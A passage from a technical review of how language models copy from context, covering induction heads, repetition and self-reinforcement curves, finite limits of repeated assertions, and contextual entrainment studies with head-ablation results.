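A model's overall preference can also obscure differences among its heads. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined five induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B while the model processed a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth attended both to the word that followed each earlier occurrence of the current word and to the words around it.

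In this prompt, the heads' preferences hardly affect what they copy, because every repetition continues with the same word. Saanum and Schulz therefore scrambled the third repetition, and two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase, so that the same word had different successors in different versions, and showed the model each version three times in mixed order. One head initially attended to successors from all the versions, but later mostly to those from the version the model was processing.

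Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head adapts during the prompt, perhaps using prediction errors. A fixed preference for longer matches could explain much of this behaviour. Scrambling changes the words before each token, so the token has a shorter match with the intact phrase. A new version has no long match until it appears again. Saanum and Schulz report attention patterns but didn't remove heads or measure predictions, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

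### People and GPT-2 on repeated passages

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) tested whether a recency bias would make a model's copying more like human memory. They showed 100 people short passages from spoken stories one word at a time, presenting each passage two to four times. At intervals, participants had to guess the next word while the previous ten words were on the screen.

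On one passage, GPT-2 small's accuracy on each word correlated with people's at 0.87 in the first presentation, 0.24 in the second and 0.05 in the third. People improved gradually, but GPT-2 was almost perfect after seeing the passage once. Some of its heads attended to the correct word in both earlier presentations, 64 and 129 words back.

Vaidya and colleagues then gave the heads in one layer a recency bias, by adding this amount to the attention score of a word k places back:

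$$b(k) = \alpha\,k^{-\gamma}$$

α and γ were chosen for each head to bring GPT-2's accuracy closer to people's. If α is 0.37 and γ is 1, the bias multiplies the previous word's attention weight by 1.45 before normalisation, but multiplies the weight of a word 64 places back by only 1.006.

In layer 6, where induction attention first appeared, the bias raised the correlation with people by about 0.2 on later presentations and lowered it by about 0.03 on the first. It also raised GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary, non-repeating stories by more than 40%, compared with about 15% in layer 9. Distant text therefore seems to help GPT-2 even when the passage isn't a repeat. The bias made GPT-2 somewhat more human-like in every layer where the researchers added it, including layers before induction attention appeared, so a change in induction heads alone can't explain the improvement.

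### Choosing an occurrence in ordinary prose

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* offers the most direct evidence about natural text, from Mistral-7B run on 100 excerpts of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Attention increased with match length. A token after a one-token match received 1.71 times as much attention as heads usually gave at that distance, compared with 3.80 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. For one head, the ratio rose from 21 after a one-token match to 176 after a two-token match.

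The paper presents this as the exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found, but the average flattens too soon to fit that. If every extra matching token multiplied attention by the same factor, a match of three or more should score at least 8.4. The flattening may occur because a head that already gives a position most of its attention can't give it much more.

Classic induction from the latest occurrence accounted for 1.7% of attention outside the sinks, or about 0.7% of all attention, since the sinks received about 60%. Most of the other attention outside the sinks went to nearby words. A small share can still matter if the heads concentrate it on the few predictions where copying helps.

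The study compared ways of choosing an earlier occurrence, using a simple rule that predicts whatever followed the chosen one. It measured how much each method improved a basic word-based forecaster's agreement with Mistral's top prediction. One method followed the attention of 16 heads. The researcher selected these heads on half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

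| Method of choosing the earlier occurrence | Gain in agreement, percentage points (two test halves) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.30 and 0.49 |
| Most frequent successor | 0.16 and 0.62 |
| Latest occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| Four methods based on text matching | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Attention of the 16 heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |

Text matching worked better than recency, and recency worked better than frequency. In one half, frequency did worse than a random choice. The heads did better than all of them. They chose the same occurrence as the longest-match method about half the time, and in about a tenth of cases they pointed to Mistral's top prediction when the longest-match method didn't.

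Within that tenth, the median distance to the chosen occurrence was 72 tokens in one half of the novels and 127 in the other. The chosen occurrence was the most recent one in only 40% and 35% of these cases, and in about four-fifths it shared no preceding token with the current position. In one example, the heads completed "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", which appeared hundreds of tokens earlier. The scene or character seems to guide the choice when the wording doesn't, although the researcher did not test this by removing heads.

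These figures describe only the cases that the longest-match method got wrong, not the heads' choices in general. Those cases were always likely to have little overlap in wording, and the study didn't measure how common occurrences with so little overlap are among all the candidates.

Experiments on random tokens can show only a limited amount about ordinary text, because shuffling and averaging remove the phrasing and subject matter that seem to guide the heads in novels, leaving mainly position. Mistral favoured the latest successors in Bajaj and colleagues' random prompts, but this preference may settle the choice only when the occurrences are otherwise equally good. In the difficult cases from the novels, a related version of the model usually followed an older occurrence. Random prompts are still better for isolating recency, because in a novel the latest occurrence is also more likely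 to belong to the same scene.

### Separating recency, frequency and match quality

The designs differ in which of the three influences they can separate.

| Design | Recency | Frequency | Match quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated word in a shuffled list | No competing occurrence | No | No |
| Anchor with many random successors | Yes | Held equal | Held equal |
| Five episodes with a two-token cue | Yes | Held equal | Yes |
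| First or latest value on request | Yes, under instruction | Held equal | Held equal |
| Scrambled phrases in Qwen | Partly, in attention only | No | Partly, in attention only |
| Whole passages repeated to people and GPT-2 | No, the successors agree | No | No |
| Novels read by Mistral | By correlation | By correlation | By correlation |

None of them varies frequency while holding the other two fixed. One could do this with the travel example by keeping one "She flew to Rome" and adding copies of "She drove to Paris" until "Paris" becomes more likely than "Rome". Swapping the cities and averaging the results would cancel the model's existing preference for either name, and moving the Rome sentence would measure the effect of recency. Under D'Angelo and colleagues' formula, "Paris" should become more likely once its count exceeds $e^\beta$, the factor by which one extra matching token multiplies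 an occurrence's weight.

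## Whether each further repetition adds more

Early experiments studied frequency in the simplest way, by repeating one sentence many times with no competing text in the prompt. They suggested that every further copy makes the next one more likely. Newer work shows that the effect of more copies depends on where in the prompt the model is predicting.

### The self-reinforcement curves

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, wanted to explain why models that write text get stuck repeating a sentence. They trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia articles, fed it a sentence 100 times in a row and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each copy. With n earlier copies in the context, the average for a sentence of L tokens is

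$$\text{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_l \mid n\text{ copies},\, x_1,\dots,x_{l-1})$$

Xu and colleagues tested repetition on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random words. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The average token probability then rose almost without interruption as more copies were added, until it reached a ceiling. They called this rise self-reinforcement.

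Probability rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable initially, which Xu and colleagues describe as stronger self-reinforcement. The difference could come from the probability scale, because adding 8 to the log-odds raises a token's probability from 1% to 97%, but from 0.01% to only 23%. The published curves show probabilities, so they can't rule this out.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same rise in models of 125 million to 65 billion parameters. In LLaMA-7B, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repetition raised the probability of even random token strings from near 0 to near 1, a larger increase than in the smaller model that Xu and colleagues tested. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and training sets explain the difference.

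Another experiment tested how little of a sentence has to stay the same. Each of 20 copies kept two tokens and replaced the others with new random ones. When the two kept tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. A single kept token with random neighbours also became more likely. Plain induction explains the result for adjacent tokens, but the other two results need a looser kind of copying.

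Yan and colleagues trace the effect to the training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model trained to predict such text therefore benefits from copying more as the count grows. This is a good explanation of why training would produce self-reinforcement, but it applies equally to a model that sums influences and to one that weighs evidence.

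### Why the curve levels off

Attention weights sum to one, so the copies of a word can't gain attention indefinitely. Suppose a head gives each copy 10 times the weight of an ordinary position, and the prompt has 90 ordinary positions. The share of attention that goes to N copies is

$$\frac{10N}{10N+90} = \frac{N}{N+9}$$

If full attention would add 6 to the word's logit, the boost grows as follows.

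| Copies | Share of attention | Boost to the logit | Share gained from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.082 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.026 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 5.5 | 0.001 |

The attention head follows the same rule for every copy, but the ninety-first copy adds almost nothing. The effects of individual repetitions therefore don't sum in the logits, even if their combined boost adds exactly to the influence of the sentence. The boost also depends on how much other text there is. Nine copies get 50% of the attention when there are 90 ordinary positions, but 8% when there are 990.

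The same share of attention can produce the slower law that D'Angelo and colleagues derived, in which log-odds grow with the logarithm of the count. If the model used the share itself as the word's probability, the odds would be N/9 and would keep growing as N increases. The boost levels off only if the head adds to the logits in proportion to its attention.

In either case, more copies never reduce the share. A curve that rises and then falls needs some other cause.

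### The same block, one clause later

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found such a curve by changing where the model made its prediction. Each prompt began with up to 30 copies of a noun. In the adjacent condition, the model predicted the word directly after the copies. In the displaced condition, a full stop followed the copies and a new sentence began, as in "calculator calculator calculator. The word I keep thinking about is".

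When the noun was next to the block, its probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies, as the earlier work would predict. Wang tested only three models in this condition. The displaced condition covered 13 models of up to 14 billion parameters, each tested on 182 to 258 nouns. Eleven predict the next token. The other two, both versions of ModernBERT, are masked models, which fill in a gap using the text on both sides. The table lists six of the 13, with probabilities averaged over nouns.

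| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability at 30 copies | Average drop per noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 | 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 43% |
| ModernBERT-large | 1 | 0.400 | 0.260 | 42% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 14% |

The last column shows Wang's main measure, which is how far each noun's probability at 30 copies is below its highest probability at any number of copies. The average drop ranged from 14% to 73%, and Wang concludes that all 13 models show a rise and fall.

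This measure overstates how general the effect is. A noun that peaks at 30 copies counts as a drop of zero, so its rise can't offset another noun's fall. If one noun went from 0.10 to 0.05 and another from 0.05 to 0.10, the average drop would be 25%, although the average probability hadn't changed. SmolLM2-1.7B has a 14% drop even though its average curve was still rising.

The average curve is a stricter test. It usually fell after a peak, often by a large amount, but not always. With the sentence above, it fell in 12 of the 13 models. But Wang used five different sentence openings, and in at least 15 of the 65 combinations of model and opening, the average was highest at 30 copies. For Qwen2.5-7B, it kept rising with four of the five openings. For Phi-3.5-mini, it fell, but from a peak of only about 0.1%.

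Wang also tested Spanish, Chinese, German and French with four multilingual models. All 42 combinations of model, language and opening had a positive average drop, and in 30 of them the average curve turned down before 30 copies. For all five openings, Qwen2.5-7B had a larger drop after instruction tuning than before it.

Depth may matter more than size. An old two-layer version of BERT, another masked model, had almost no drop, while a four-layer version had a 52% drop. This would fit a mechanism in which later layers counteract earlier ones, but one pair of models is weak evidence for it.

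### What causes the fall

Wang tested four of the models with the 30 copies deleted or replaced. Deleting the copies, or replacing them with assorted nouns or 30 copies of "table", left the original noun with a probability of about 0.001 or less. Replacing them with words related to the noun gave it a probability of 0.012 to 0.031, compared with 0.042 to 0.260 for the exact copies. The related words themselves gained much more, reaching a combined probability of 0.105 to 0.316.

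These replacements show that the noun gets its high probability from exact copies and not just from the topic. They are less informative about the fall in probability, because a prompt without the noun doesn't raise its probability to begin with. Cutting the block from 30 copies to three tests the fall more directly, although it also shortens the prompt. The cut made the noun more likely in ModernBERT-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-7B, and made the noun less likely in OLMo-2-7B, where its probability peaks at ten copies.

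A pilot experiment on 50 nouns helps rule out length as the cause of the rise and fall in probability. Its prompts stated that "the answer is calculator", then gave the repeated block, and ended with "the answer is". When assorted nouns or copies of "table" filled the block, the probability of the stated answer didn't rise and fall as the block grew.

When copies of the answer filled the block, extra copies mostly helped. In OLMo-2-7B, the answer's probability rose all the way from 0.27 with one copy to 0.62 with 30. In ModernBERT-large, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Wang emphasises that three of the four models still had a small drop per noun, but the average curves for OLMo-2-7B and ModernBERT-large look more like those in the adjacent condition than those in the displaced one.

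The expectation that a new sentence will introduce a new word can't be the main cause of the drop. Wang tested this by varying the opening of the sentence after the block. Some openings called for the repeated word, such as "The word repeated above is", and others called for a different one, such as "Changing the subject, the new word is". With four types of opening and four models, 15 of the 16 average curves turned down. In OLMo-2-7B, the drop was largest (66%) for openings that called for the repeated word and smallest (28%) for those that called for a new word.

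Wang measured last-layer attention from the point of prediction for ten nouns, averaged over heads. In the three next-token models, the block's share of attention grew while the noun's probability fell.

| Model | Copies | Attention to the block | Probability of the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 → 30 | 0.14 → 0.47 | 0.125 → 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 → 30 | 0.16 → 0.29 | 0.134 → 0.106 |
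| OLMo-2-7B | 10 → 30 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.058 → 0.042 |

In ModernBERT-large, attention to the block changed little, from 0.09 at three copies to 0.14 at 30.

Growing attention and falling probability would make sense if much of the added attention came from heads that suppress repeated words, like the one McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. An average over heads can't show this, because it combines heads that copy with heads that suppress. Wang didn't alter any attention weights or internal states, so the cause is still unknown. All the nouns were single tokens, so the result may not hold for longer names or phrases.

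### A limit to repetition

Wang stopped at 30 copies. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) study what happens as the number of copies grows without limit. Their prompts contain a question, many copies of one assertion, such as "'Five' is true", and a cue for the answer. They measure the log-odds of the asserted answer over the model's original answer.

The paper proves that these log-odds approach a finite limit as the number of repetitions grows. If the limit is positive, the asserted answer must eventually become the more probable one. If it is negative, no number of repetitions will change the answer for good. In the paper's experiments, some answers changed almost at once, some changed only after many repetitions, and some didn't change.

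The proof relies on rotary position embedding, which many current models use to represent word order. This method rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the matching score between two tokens is a sum of a fixed number of waves that vary with the distance between them. In the first layer, the copies of the assertion have the same keys and values and differ only in their distance from the answer position. As the number of copies grows, the average over these distances approaches a fixed value, much as the average height of a wave settles over many cycles. A head's output is the ratio of two such averages, so it also approaches a fixed value.

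When the input to the rest of the layer settles, its output settles too. Late copies of the assertion also become nearly identical, so the next layer receives an almost periodic input, and the same argument applies there and in every later layer. The proof assumes an unlimited context window, internal states that stay within fixed bounds, and no other source of position information.

Hu and colleagues' proof implies that the limit depends only on the repeated assertion and the last token of the prompt, although they say it depends on the question. The question has a fixed number of tokens, and each can have only a bounded weight. As the copies multiply, the question's share of attention therefore goes to zero, both at the answer position and in the late copies, and the same argument applies at every layer. Two unrelated questions, each followed by endless copies of "'Five' is true" and the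 same cue, would lead to identical predictions. The comparison would still differ between them because their original answers differ, but a question's support for its original answer could not help that answer survive.

With a realistic number of copies, the question can still have a large influence. Suppose one of its tokens has 5,000 times the weight of each token in a ten-token assertion. After 1,000 copies of the assertion, that question token still gets a third of the attention. After a million, it gets 0.05%. If a model still gives the same answer after 1,000 repetitions, that may be because the question hasn't yet lost its influence, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the answer would stay the same after a million.

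The experiments used six models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Hu and colleagues counted a layer's contribution to the log-odds as settled if its remaining variation was small compared with the total shift. The table gives the percentage of attention layers that had settled after 1,000 repetitions.

| Model | OpenBookQA, 10% tolerance | OpenBookQA, 1% tolerance | SimpleQA, 1% tolerance |
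|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 98.1 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 78.9 | 72.8 |
| Apollo-1-4B | 99.0 | 79.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.5 | 83.8 | 92.7 |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.0 | 86.7 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.0 | 47.6 | 75.8 |

By then, most layers and the predicted distribution over next tokens were barely changing. This is good evidence that the effect of repetition levels off in practice, but it doesn't prove that the models had reached their final limits, because a slow loss of attention to the question would look almost flat over a few hundred repetitions.

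Hu and colleagues also estimated the limit from the model's internal states and used its sign to predict whether the answer would change. Their predictions were right 80% to 86% of the time on average. Because the internal states came from a run with the same number of repetitions as the answer being predicted, this tests their approximation more than their ability to forecast answers.

The predictions also provide little evidence about answers that never change. The paper reports both accuracy and F1, which doesn't count correct predictions of no change. If F1 treats a changed answer as the positive case, the two scores together imply that correct predictions of no change made up less than a tenth of cases in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 for changes from a wrong answer to a right one rose from 20% at 750 repetitions to 99% at 1,000. If the questions were the same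 at both lengths, many of those answers hadn't settled at 750.

### What this means for the three views

The summing view is consistent with a boost that levels off. It is also consistent with the fall in Wang's displaced condition, because two terms that each level off can add up to a total that rises and then falls. For example, copying heads might add 6N/(N + 3) to the log-odds and suppressing heads might subtract 6N/(N + 30), where each term depends only on the number of copies, N. The total would then be about 2.5 with three copies, 3.1 with ten and 2.5 again with 30.

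More copies help in one context and hurt in another, which is harder to explain. Between 10 and 30 copies, OLMo-2-7B's average probability fell from 0.058 to 0.042 in the displaced condition but rose from 0.50 to 0.62 when the prompt had already stated the answer. The changes in log-odds were about −0.3 and +0.5. Because the effect changes direction on both scales, the choice of scale can't explain the interaction. The two experiments used different sets of nouns and averaged probabilities before any conversion to log-odds, so the comparison is imperfect, but it favours the interactive view.

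Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions don't act as accumulating evidence. Their theorem conflicts with any formula in which log-odds grow forever, including the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to at most 128 examples. But log-odds would have a finite limit even in a model that weighed evidence perfectly. Identical sentences in one prompt aren't independent observations, so after the first few, another copy adds almost no information and the evidence should level off. Final layer normalisation also limits how large the logits can become, whatever the prompt contains.

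Wang's result is a bigger problem for the evidence view. After "The word repeated above is", 30 copies of "calculator" are at least as good evidence for "calculator" as ten, yet the repeated word's probability fell in all four models Wang tested with such openings. A supporter could reply that long repetition suggests a damaged or unusual text, where ordinary sentences are a poor guide to what comes next. That reply would need testing, for example by checking whether the lost probability goes to the kinds of words that follow long repetitions in the training data.

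An experiment could decide between the views by intervening on attention heads while keeping the prompt length fixed. One prompt would have 30 copies of the noun, and the other would have three copies and 27 different nouns. Each would have two versions, one ending directly after the block of nouns and one ending in a new sentence. The researchers would use separate prompts to identify the copying heads and the suppressing heads. In the run with 30 copies, they would then replace the outputs of the copying heads alone, the suppressing heads alone, and both together with those from the run with three. Each time, they would record the log-odds of the repeated noun over a rival that appears in neither block.

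If the influences add, replacing both groups should change the log-odds by the sum of the two separate changes, and this change should be the same with either ending. If suppression responds to copying, as it does in GPT-2 small, the separate changes shouldn't add up to the joint one. On the evidence view, the model treats 30 copies of "calculator" as evidence that the text repeats its words, so a new word such as "window" should also become more likely to repeat after it has occurred once. Replacing the outputs of heads that copy only "calculator" should not change that effect.

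## Whether copying ignores meaning

A copying head applies the same rule to any token, so it could raise the scores of "calculator" and "Munich" equally, whatever the prompt is about. Researchers have tested this by putting a word or sentence before a factual question and varying how it relates to the question.

### Planting true, false and random context

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They built prompts from 15 relations in LRE, a collection of simple facts such as countries and their capitals. They placed one of four contexts before a question like "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

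| Context | Example | Planted word |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| False | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

The false statement is about a different fruit, so it doesn't contradict the correct answer, "orange".

They ran GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with and without each context. The table gives the average rise in the planted word's logit for the three contexts that aren't false. It also gives the change in the planted word's log-odds over the correct answer.

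| Model | Logit: related | Logit: irrelevant | Logit: random | Log-odds: related | Log-odds: irrelevant | Log-odds: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.23 | 4.59 | 1.44 | 2.27 | 4.70 | 1.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.10 | 3.05 | 1.89 | 2.91 | 4.11 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.63 | 3.84 | 3.91 | 2.79 | 4.56 | 5.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.08 | 4.92 | 4.01 | 3.33 | 6.15 | 5.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.43 | 4.58 | 4.33 | 1.55 | 4.47 | 5.28 |

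The random condition is the best evidence that any token becomes more likely after appearing in the context. "Promotion" has nothing to do with mangoes, and because it is the whole context, the prompt contains no earlier pattern for an induction head to continue. But the planted words usually remained unlikely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the planted word in a related sentence had an average probability of 3%, compared with 47% for the correct answer.

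The related sentences also made the correct answer more likely. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but after a sentence about the main language of Russia, its top answers included "Spanish". Part of the gap between the related and irrelevant columns therefore comes from this increase rather than from weaker copying.

These averages come close to a test of interaction, because the related and irrelevant conditions use much the same sentences. For example, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" is related to a question about Nigeria's capital but irrelevant to one about mangoes. In all five models, the sentences raised the planted word's log-odds over the correct answer more when they were irrelevant. But the mix of sentences isn't identical in the two conditions, and the difference is smaller when measured on the planted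 word's logit alone, and is reversed in Llama-2-7B.

Niu and colleagues present charts in which words planted in false statements consistently got a larger boost than words planted in true ones. They conclude that copying is mechanical but that meaning affects its strength. However, the false word is also surprising where it appears, so either falsehood or surprise could explain the larger boost. Testing true but little-known facts would help separate the two.

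### Switching off the entrainment heads

Because heads can substitute for one another, Niu and colleagues searched for a set of heads to switch off together. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that multiplies the head's output by 0 or 1, and training adjusted a number that controls each switch. A hard switch provides no gradient for training, so they used a smooth approximation to calculate the adjustments, a method called differentiable masking. The training objective favoured a large gap between the correct answer and the planted word, and penalised switching off many heads.

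For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. These are the results on held-out questions:

| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of planted word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of planted word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

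The boost to the planted word fell from 4.24 logits to 0.14. The context still raised the correct answer by 1.72 logits, compared with 1.17 before, so the model kept using the helpful part of the context after most of the copying was gone. Because the search selected for heads with roughly this combination of effects, the result shows that such a set exists but doesn't establish that the model has a circuit devoted to entrainment.

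One of the paper's examples suggests that the heads do more than copy tokens. The model was given "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. It ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth. With the 36 heads turned off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. A head that only promoted tokens it attended to could not account for "Berlin", which was not in the prompt, so these heads, or later components that depend on them, must also carry information about Germany.

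Turning the heads off left most other abilities largely intact. Average accuracy on ten subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, went from 56.3% to 55.5%. On spelling correction and translation from examples, the rate at which the correct answer appeared among the model's top three fell by at most three percentage points. For most other relations, the correct answer appeared in the top ten about as often as before, but for naming a landmark's continent, the rate fell from 97% to 83%. The top-three figures for the relations are less useful because, with the heads off, they match the top-ten figures in all 15 cases, which suggests an error in the table.

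Niu and colleagues argue that the heads are specific to each relation, since their search selected a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each one. But the search also selects different sets for the same relation. Five further runs on capitals selected 60 to 96 heads each, and any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads. This overlap is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but some of the differences between relations could also be noise in the search.

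A better test is to switch off the 36 heads for capitals and ask a different kind of question. When the question was about a country's largest city, this widened the gap between the correct answer and the planted word by 98% as much as switching off the heads for largest cities. When it was about the tool used in a task, the effect was 24% as large as switching off the heads for tools. The heads seem to be partly shared, especially between similar questions.

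### Opposite trends with model size

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the same boost in two families of open models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. They fitted a power law, in which N is the number of parameters and E is the boost:

$$E(N) = a\,N^{b}$$

A positive exponent b means that the boost grows with size, and a negative one means that it shrinks.

| Planted context | Cerebras-GPT, 111M → 13B | Exponent | Pythia, 410M → 12B | Exponent |
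|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9.69 → 2.30 | −0.330 | 4.85 → 2.06 | −0.258 |
| Related true statement | 7.06 → 3.90 | −0.135 | 4.78 → 3.69 | −0.089 |
| Irrelevant true statement | 3.02 → 4.61 | +0.091 | 2.09 → 2.72 | +0.078 |
| Random word | 0.82 → 1.97 | +0.217 | 1.68 → 2.78 | +0.156 |

In Cerebras-GPT, a tenfold increase in size roughly halves the boost from a false statement and multiplies the boost from a random word by about 1.6. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all eight exponents. But the exponents describe only the sizes tested, and the false-statement curve is already flattening, with a boost of 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters, 2.77 at 6.7 billion and 2.30 at 13 billion.

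Kukreja and colleagues infer that two processes strengthen as models get larger. One copies whatever is in the context, and the other filters out content that conflicts with stored knowledge. Filtering works only on meaningful content, so it would not offset the stronger copying of a random word.

The change in a single logit is ambiguous, but the opposite trends also appear in log-odds. In Cerebras-GPT, a false statement raised the log-odds of the planted word over the correct answer by 6.50 in the smallest model and 1.07 in the largest, while a random word raised them by 0.73 and 2.18. The published Pythia differences don't match the logits they should come from, but recalculating them gives trends in the same directions.

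About a third of the fall in the logit boost from false statements comes from a rise in the planted word's logit without context. That logit rose on average from 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 6.19 in the largest, perhaps because larger models are better at predicting what kind of answer is plausible, and Munich fits. With the context, the word's average logit fell from 13.35 to 8.49. The paper reports no consistent trend in the logits of planted words without context, but this condition does show one.

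Unlike the false statements in *Llama See, Llama Do*, these statements also contradict the correct answer and repeat the question's wording, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". An induction head can continue that pattern with "Munich", which it can't do with a lone random word. The two conditions therefore test different kinds of copying as well as different meanings. "The capital of Germany is calculator" would put a random word into the matching pattern, while "Munich is Germany's capital" would state the falsehood without that pattern.

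Even with better controls, opposite trends wouldn't establish that there are two processes. One group of copying heads could produce both trends if the heads in larger models attended more to isolated words and less to false answers. Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse heads, layers or circuits.

The results may depend on which models were tested as well as on their size. Both families date from 2023 and consist of base models, which have had no instruction tuning. In the five models that Niu and colleagues tested, the boost to random words was also smallest in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. But the boost to random words was slightly larger in Llama-3.1-8B than in Llama-2-13B, and the boost from related statements did not clearly fall as model size increased.

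### From words to sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure to whole sentences in 26 open models from seven families, including two of about 70 billion parameters. They put a sentence c before a question q, then calculated how much more probable the same sentence became as the response. For a sentence of L tokens, the measure is

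$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big[\ln p(c_i \mid c, q, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}) - \ln p(c_i \mid q, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})\Big]$$

One set of tests used facts from LRE, for example placing "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?". The other used opinions based on the World Values Survey.

The sentences became more probable whether they were true, false or opinions. Across 16 relations and six models, log probability rose by an average of 2.02 nats per token after a true statement, which multiplies a typical token's probability by about 7.5.

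For opinions, the effect fell as model size increased, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). It also fell for true statements from LRE, but it rose slightly for false statements, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found for single words.

The two results measure different things. In the sentence test, the model receives the earlier words before predicting each new one, so plain induction can copy most of the sentence. Only "France" is false in "Tokyo is part of France", so an average over the whole sentence is weak evidence of whether larger models avoid copying the false word.

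Log-probability also has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed 1. If a larger model already predicts an ordinary sentence well, repeating the sentence can't improve the prediction as much, so the measure can fall even if copying is just as strong. False sentences remain improbable without the context, so their probability can rise more. This might explain the exception, and reporting the probabilities with and without context separately would help to test it.

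Larger models also made more use of context they weren't repeating. An opinion in the prompt raised the probability of other sentences that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question. The increase was about 0.4–0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest larger models pick up more of the topic and style.

Context also changed the answers that models wrote freely. For the six models on LRE, average accuracy was 74.1% without context, 55.9% after a true statement about something else and 46.5% after a false one. Accuracy fell less for instruction-tuned models. The false statement didn't always lower accuracy more than the true one. Base Gemma-2-9B scored 7.6% after the true statement and 29.3% after the false one.

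Liu and Chu looked for shared heads by running a search like that of Niu and colleagues for each relation, then keeping the heads that turned up in at least half of the searches. These made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads.

| Heads switched off | Rise in sentence's log-probability per token | Accuracy, no context | Accuracy, true statement as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
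| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Some heads clearly reduce copying across relations, but removing them leaves about half of the effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) similarly proposes a "mixed-circuit account" instead of many narrow circuits.

Copying isn't the only way that context distracts a model. In base Gemma-2-9B, switching off the heads for each relation cut the sentence effect from 2.42 to 0.56, but accuracy with context rose only from 7.8% to 9.5%, so most of the lost accuracy must have another cause.

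### Copying words and copying meanings

Entrainment studies treat copying as a single process whose strength may vary. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* instead distinguishes two kinds of attention heads, which can work in parallel. Token induction heads copy the next token, as in the standard account. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the tokeniser has split it into several tokens.

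The researchers found these heads with activation patching. They placed a word such as "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", after a sequence of random tokens, and then repeated the sequence. They took each head's output just before the word would recur and inserted it into a run on a prompt with a different first half. If the head copies only the next token, it should make "w" more likely. If it also makes the later "ax" more likely, it may be carrying the whole word. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured how much more likely the next one became.

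Few heads were near the top of both rankings. Token heads mostly attended to the next token, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word. Earlier research suggests that models store a word's meaning there.

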